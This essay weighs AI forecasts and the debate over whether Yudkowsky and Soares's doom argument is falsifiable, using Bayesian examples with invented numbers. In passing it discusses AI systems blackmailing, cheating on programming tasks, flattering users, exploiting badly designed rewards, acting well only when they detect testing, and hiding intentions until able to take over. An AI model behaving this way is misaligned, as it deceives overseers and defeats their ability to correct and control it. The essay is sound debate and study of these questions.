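Forecasters often grade their own forecasts, since they know best what they meant and outsiders rarely do it. But they also decide which of their sentences count as predictions, and they remember their forecasts as better than they were, as Fischhoff and Beyth found when they studied people's predictions about Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a good test because it is so specific. It describes month by month how AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. In early 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, compared the story with what had happened by the end of 2025. It judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. For the quantitative ones, it estimated very roughly that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace, or about eight months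 of predicted progress in twelve months.

One measurable prediction was that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, by the middle of 2025. The best published scores that August were about 75%. Anyone can look up both numbers and see that the prediction was somewhat too optimistic. The story also describes agents in the same period as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. That was true, but it has been true at almost any time since 2023, and someone who expected much slower progress would have written the same thing.

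It isn't surprising that the numbers came out worse than the descriptions, because a description can be stretched to fit what happened, unlike a score. You would see the same gap even if the authors had been equally wrong about the general shape of events and the speed, though they may have foreseen the shape better. They deserve credit for putting figures in their story and for publishing a score that makes them look too hasty. To test whether their descriptions were as good as they think, they could mix those from *AI 2027* with some from people who expected slower progress, remove the names, and ask an outsider which ones fit 2025 best.

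## Weigh an argument whose decisive test may come too late

Anyone can check *AI 2027* against events as its dates pass, and could already do so at the end of 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares's main prediction, that a superintelligence would kill everybody, is harder to check because nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true. It would also go untested if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Only a long and peaceful life alongside one would settle the question, by showing that the prediction was wrong.

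### The charge

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett and colleagues argue that this makes the book's case unscientific. Since they run an AI company, and their critics tell them that its work will destroy the world, they have a strong motive to find the book wrong. That is a good reason to check which passages and examples they chose, but it doesn't answer their argument, which goes roughly like this:

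1. A prediction about future AI is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it. (They don't ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence, which they agree would be unreasonable.)
2. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is about existing training methods, so existing models should show signs of what it predicts.
3. The book's main chapter on the subject offers almost no research on real models. It has a fictional dialogue of about 800 words and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company.
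4. The online supplement lists six kinds of bad behaviour by real models, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and flattery, and calls them signs of "alien drives". But humans do all these things.
5. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't cover, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this because developers trained the models to sound friendly.
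6. If nothing people can observe today would count against the theory, it is "functionally unfalsifiable" and gives no good reason to expect a catastrophe.

The demand for evidence from real systems is the most disputed step. One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum that a chain of reasoning is evidence too. If a person can think of a way for an AI to behave well during training and differently afterwards, a more capable AI could presumably think of it as well. This is a fair reason to worry, but it shows only that such deception is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that a mature AI is "vanishingly unlikely" to share our preferences.

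The argument about whether the bad behaviour is alien or human has made little progress. S.K., a reader who replied to the essay, mentions GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which is hard to describe as an ordinary human drive. S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide. Both sides are sorting known cases into categories that nobody defined beforehand, so the cases don't give either side much support.

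Barnett and colleagues answer the point about friendly training by imagining a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The coworker might be plotting to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible goals for sharing cookies aren't generous, but nobody would take the idea seriously without specific evidence. They are right that counting the motives you can imagine doesn't tell you how common each one is. But we trust the coworker because people have shared food for thousands of years and have seldom poisoned it, and there is no such record for AI systems more powerful than we are. The analogy also leaves out chatbot training, which is a little like spending months rewarding the coworker for every act that looks generous.

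The essay calls the theory unfalsifiable, but it also treats the good behaviour of today's AI as evidence against the theory, which would make it falsifiable. The most sensible reading is that the theory seems to predict trouble now, and that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid that implication by saying present behaviour reveals little. On that reading, the complaint is about how they defend the theory, and they could answer it by saying what they expect from present systems.

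### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Barnett had made a similar criticism earlier, in reply to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement that it wanted AI development stopped. He complained that its researchers rarely made novel predictions about anything that would happen before the disaster they warned about. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, while several people at the institute seemed to put it above 80%.

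Daniel Kokotajlo, who later published *AI 2027*, replied that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to another theory. If doom and safety predict the same things until the decisive event, no observation before then can favour either, and safety is just as unfalsifiable as doom. So it is a mistake to call doom unfalsifiable and therefore false. A critic can say only that doom seemed unlikely to begin with and that no evidence expected before the event would change this.

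Another participant objected that some theories rule out more than others. One theory might be that the sky is green, a second that it isn't, and a third that it could be either. Looking at the sky will contradict one of the first two but can't contradict the third. Kokotajlo answered that the third theory can still lose credibility relative to one that predicted blue.

Each of them is partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a vague theory gives ten possible colours 10% each, while a bold one gives blue 90% and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other nine. If the sky is blue, the odds shift towards the bold theory by a factor of 9. If it is green, they shift towards the vague theory by the same factor. So you can test a theory that allows everything, as Kokotajlo says, but only if its supporters attach probabilities to what it allows. If they say only that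 any colour is possible, they never have to admit that a blue sky is evidence against their theory.

Barnett and colleagues say that developers make AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, so a long run of models that became steadily harder to control would count against their view. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory seems to be compatible with early AI behaving either well or badly. If so, good behaviour should count at least slightly against it.

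Their defenders can't claim that early behaviour isn't evidence, because the supplement says that its six bad cases "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". If bad behaviour raises the probability of a theory, good behaviour has to lower it, even if only slightly. Suppose you think doom is 50% likely and serious misbehaviour this year is 10% likely, and you would raise your estimate of doom to 77% if the misbehaviour happened. A year without it must then lower your estimate to 47%, since 10% of 77 plus 90% of 47 is 50.

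One critic used this rule against the institute, whose confidence seemed to have grown over the years. The critic argued that its researchers must have seen something that supported their view, so the opposite result would have weakened it, and the view was falsifiable all along. Someone replied that a mathematician can learn a new fact without observing anything. That is true, and thinking harder may explain part of the institute's growing confidence, but it doesn't explain the part that comes from observed cases of blackmail and cheating.

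Kokotajlo also asked whether Barnett would make the same complaint about him. Barnett said he wouldn't, because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next few years. Yet Kokotajlo describes his views as similar to the institute's, only less extreme. Barnett therefore objects mainly to people who believe AI may kill everybody without saying what they expect to see first, and less to the belief itself.

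### Before there were telescopes

A true claim may also give no reason to expect evidence yet. The clearest version of this reply came in the comments on a post by Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about one blogger's review of the book. A defender of the book imagined someone who says, before the telescope is invented, that the planets are worlds like ours and that many have moons, but whose only argument is convoluted and perhaps invalid.

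You would be right not to believe this person, but the defender says it would be wrong to count "no proof" against the claim. People without telescopes would see no moons whether or not any existed, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If you gave the idea a probability of 1% before you heard the bad argument, you should still give it about 1%, and your real reason for disbelieving it is that it seemed unlikely from the start.

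Someone answered that people at the time could have made many other guesses, for example that the planets had plants or different kinds of men on them. Whoever chose moons would have been lucky rather than wise. The defender thought this missed the point, which didn't depend on whether the claim was true. The defender was logically right, but the answer shows the limits of the comparison. If a claim can't be tested because there are no telescopes, the missing test shouldn't count against it, but that doesn't make the claim more likely. Anyone who has gone from 1% to over 80% on doom must have had some other reason, presumably the argument about what training does to a mind, and that argument has to be strong enough to justify the whole increase.

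The same critic said that the failure of a whole book by leading advocates to convince the reviewer was evidence against their claim. The defender replied that this would follow only if the claim implied that convincing evidence should exist by now, and that the book was a short introduction for the general public. Skilled advocates usually find the evidence if there is any, so their failure to find it should count against the claim, but only slightly if the evidence would be hard to get whether or not the claim is true.

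The defender also accepted that absence of evidence sometimes counts. If an argument for doom predicted that every AI as large as Claude would be obviously sociopathic, it would deserve criticism now. So the telescope reply protects only versions of the argument in which early AI is likely to look fine.

### What should happen on the way

Yudkowsky has answered the demand for earlier predictions by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out because forecasters usually do better on the near future than on the distant future. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that scientists can make a reasonable climate projection for 2100 even though nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead.

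The best response came from a participant who accepted the example. A climate projection for 2100 almost always implies something about the climate in 2040 and 2070, and you would distrust one that didn't, even though you wouldn't expect it to tell you whether it will rain tomorrow. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where it will appear in the sky before then, though perhaps not what colour it is. People who predicted that Covid would infect millions within five months also had some idea of the number after two months. We can expect somebody who knows the endpoint to make a few earlier predictions that come from the theory itself, but not to predict everything on the way.

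The defender offered a harder case, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. You can't say when it will decay, but you can be almost certain it will do so within an hour, because its chance of surviving that long is about one in a billion billion. Even here, the theory implies probabilities for the time in between, such as a 50% chance that the atom lasts one minute and a 25% chance that it lasts two. If it were still there after ten minutes, which should happen about once in a thousand tries, you would start to wonder whether you had the half-life right.

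Another participant mentioned Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed that people would fly because birds do, centuries before anyone had a working design. In the same way, human intelligence shows that intelligence is possible, and nothing suggests that ours is the maximum. Barnett didn't object to using this to argue that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he did object to using it to claim that doom is more than 80% likely. Leonardo could infer from birds that flight was possible, but not that most early aircraft would crash, and the analogy doesn't support such a high probability of doom either.

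People worried about AI have made some intermediate predictions, but many of these don't distinguish their view from that of people who expect AI to turn out well. One participant expected a fairly safe AI, such as a chatbot able to do many office jobs, to come before a deadly one, and added that being right about this probably wouldn't make anyone take the danger more seriously. It shouldn't, because the optimists predict the same chatbot. Another expected that researchers would still have no clear theory of how to give an AI the right goals. Barnett and colleagues agree, saying that OpenAI made its models more obedient by patching problems rather than by finding a key solution.

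Predictions that AI systems will exploit badly designed rewards have the same weakness. Another reader in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues pointed to a 1998 paper about a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Specialists knew about this kind of failure before the institute existed, and anyone who had read their work would have expected more such failures, whatever they thought about extinction.

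A prediction about the trend would be more useful. Barnett and colleagues say that models became "dramatically more controllable" between GPT-1 and GPT-5, so they should expect serious disobedience in unfamiliar situations to keep getting rarer as models become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares should expect it to become more common at some point, once models have enough power to get what they want in new ways. Each side could write down the rate it expects for the next few models.

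S.K. argues that this test might not work because today's best models can probably tell when someone is testing them, and a model that knows it couldn't escape or take over has little reason to try. If so, low rates of disobedience would fit both theories. That may well be right, but a pessimist who believes it should say so before the test and name a level of ability at which this explanation would no longer apply.

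### Ninety per cent and forty-five

How much a few years of good behaviour by AI should reassure you depends on how probable each side thought it was. Suppose you start with even odds between a safety view and a doom view, and use one of these invented pairs of probabilities:

| Chance of good behaviour if the safety view is right | Chance if the doom view is right | Safety view's probability after good behaviour | After bad behaviour |
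|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% | 67% | 15% |

With the top pair, both sides expected good behaviour, so seeing it raises the probability of the safety view only from 50% to 51%. This is the situation S.K. describes. With the bottom pair, good behaviour doubles the odds on safety, because the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 45. Even with the top pair, bad behaviour would double the odds on doom.

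You can't apply the factor of 2 again for each friendly conversation. Ten doublings would make the odds more than a thousand to one, and people have millions of conversations with AI every day. But if a model is friendly in all of them for the same reason, whether that is real goodwill or training to sound friendly, the conversations are closer to one observation than to a million. You learn more from a model in a new kind of situation, such as one where it could gain something by misbehaving and has no sign that anyone is watching.

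These probabilities are of little use unless people write them down first. Suppose a pessimist doesn't. After a quiet year, she says she always thought good behaviour 90% likely, because a weak AI has every reason to cooperate. If the year had been full of scandals, she would have said she gave bad behaviour a 55% chance. Each claim sounds reasonable on its own, but the two probabilities add up to 145%. Fischhoff's students, as a group, made the same mistake with the four endings to the Gurkha war. An optimist can make it too, by treating a quiet year as proof that AI is safe and a bad year as the usual trouble with a new technology.

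People can honestly misremember their earlier estimates by enough to produce the difference between the two rows. A pessimist who gave good behaviour a 45% chance and later recalls giving it 90% has wiped out nearly all of the evidence against her view, perhaps without knowing it.

### A laboratory head on theory

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, says that theoretical arguments about AI motives contain hidden assumptions. He thinks one of the most important is that an AI must single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, and writes that "what we see in practice has diverged from the simple theoretical model". Anthropic's researchers find that models are much more complicated psychologically and pick up many humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from. This is a reason to trust such arguments only as far as their assumptions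 are true of real models.

Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a position nobody holds. Yudkowsky objected that even a paperclip maximiser, the standard imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, isn't "monomaniacally" focused. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also describes the preferences of a mature AI as "complicated", so evidence that models have many preferences doesn't contradict it, and an AI with many strange preferences might leave as little room for people as an AI with only one.

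Amodei's evidence about humanlike motives is more of a challenge to the book. If models take on human motives from human writing, at least some of those motives should be kind, and it is harder to argue that an AI's goals would leave no place for people. But Amodei's company sells these models, and the motives researchers see in them now may not last through much more training of a different kind. His evidence weakens the book's theory but doesn't provide a reliable forecast.

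### Small steps or one try

The reader of the bear fat post who compared AI developers to a driver in fog agreed with Yudkowsky more than the comparison suggests. The reader found it terrifying that people would drive when their stopping distance is longer than the distance they can see. But the reader also thought that a driver who waits to see the whole road will never leave the bottom of the mountain, and doubted that anyone could persuade everybody to stop. The reader therefore preferred to drive a little further if no cliff is in sight, look again, and correct course.

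Yudkowsky and Soares think this fails at the most important step. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they divide the future into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, when the AI is too weak to resist. The ideas have to work "on the first try" in the second, because an AI that wanted to kill people would then succeed.

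Barnett and colleagues ask why there should be such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and that AI systems will probably go through a similar stage, when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They also imagine people engineering their descendants to be smarter over many generations. The enhanced humans might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but there would be plenty of chances to notice problems before then.

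Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to dragons that people try to enslave. They say it doesn't matter how slowly the dragons grow, because once mature they will "nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. That is true, but the enhanced humans in their own story don't exist either. Neither story can show how AI will develop, though both make their writers' assumptions clear. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that AI will hide its intentions until it can win, while Barnett and colleagues assume that it will give itself away early.

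Gradual progress doesn't remove the problem of the first try. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could overpower people if it wanted to, and everything people have learned by then will come from systems too weak to do so. A shopkeeper who has trusted an assistant with the till for years still takes a new risk when she hands over the keys to the safe. Those years gave her some evidence of the assistant's honesty, unless the assistant was patient enough to ignore small sums and wait for the large one.

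S.K. uses *AI 2027* as an example of correction failing even though there are several steps. In that story, the second major model still does roughly what its developers want. The third picks up bad aims in training, and nobody notices because the researchers can't read its reasoning. The fourth works against them. A story can't show how likely this is, but it can identify a condition that people can check. *AI 2027* says that if AI systems still think in mostly honest English when they take over AI research, problems will be much easier to spot, and the story would then be more optimistic.

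Whether small steps are safe also depends on how quickly they follow one another. Suppose developers need four months to discover a serious fault in a model, find the cause and confirm that they have fixed it. If two years pass between the first AI that can resist people in small ways and the first that could defeat them, developers have time for six rounds of correction, but if only three months pass, they don't have time for one. These figures are invented, but both sides could estimate the real ones, and we would learn more about safety from those estimates than from comparisons with dragons or Microsoft.

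People who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about what to do. S.K. says that nobody should build a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide, even if the other 80% were utopia. Barnett puts the risk below 20% and thinks the benefits outweigh it, because without advanced AI most people now alive will probably die and leave behind a much poorer world. He also thinks a global pause would mainly delay the benefits and do little to make AI safer. Stopping the training of new models for a few months would test part of that last claim, by showing how many faults researchers could find and fix in existing models.
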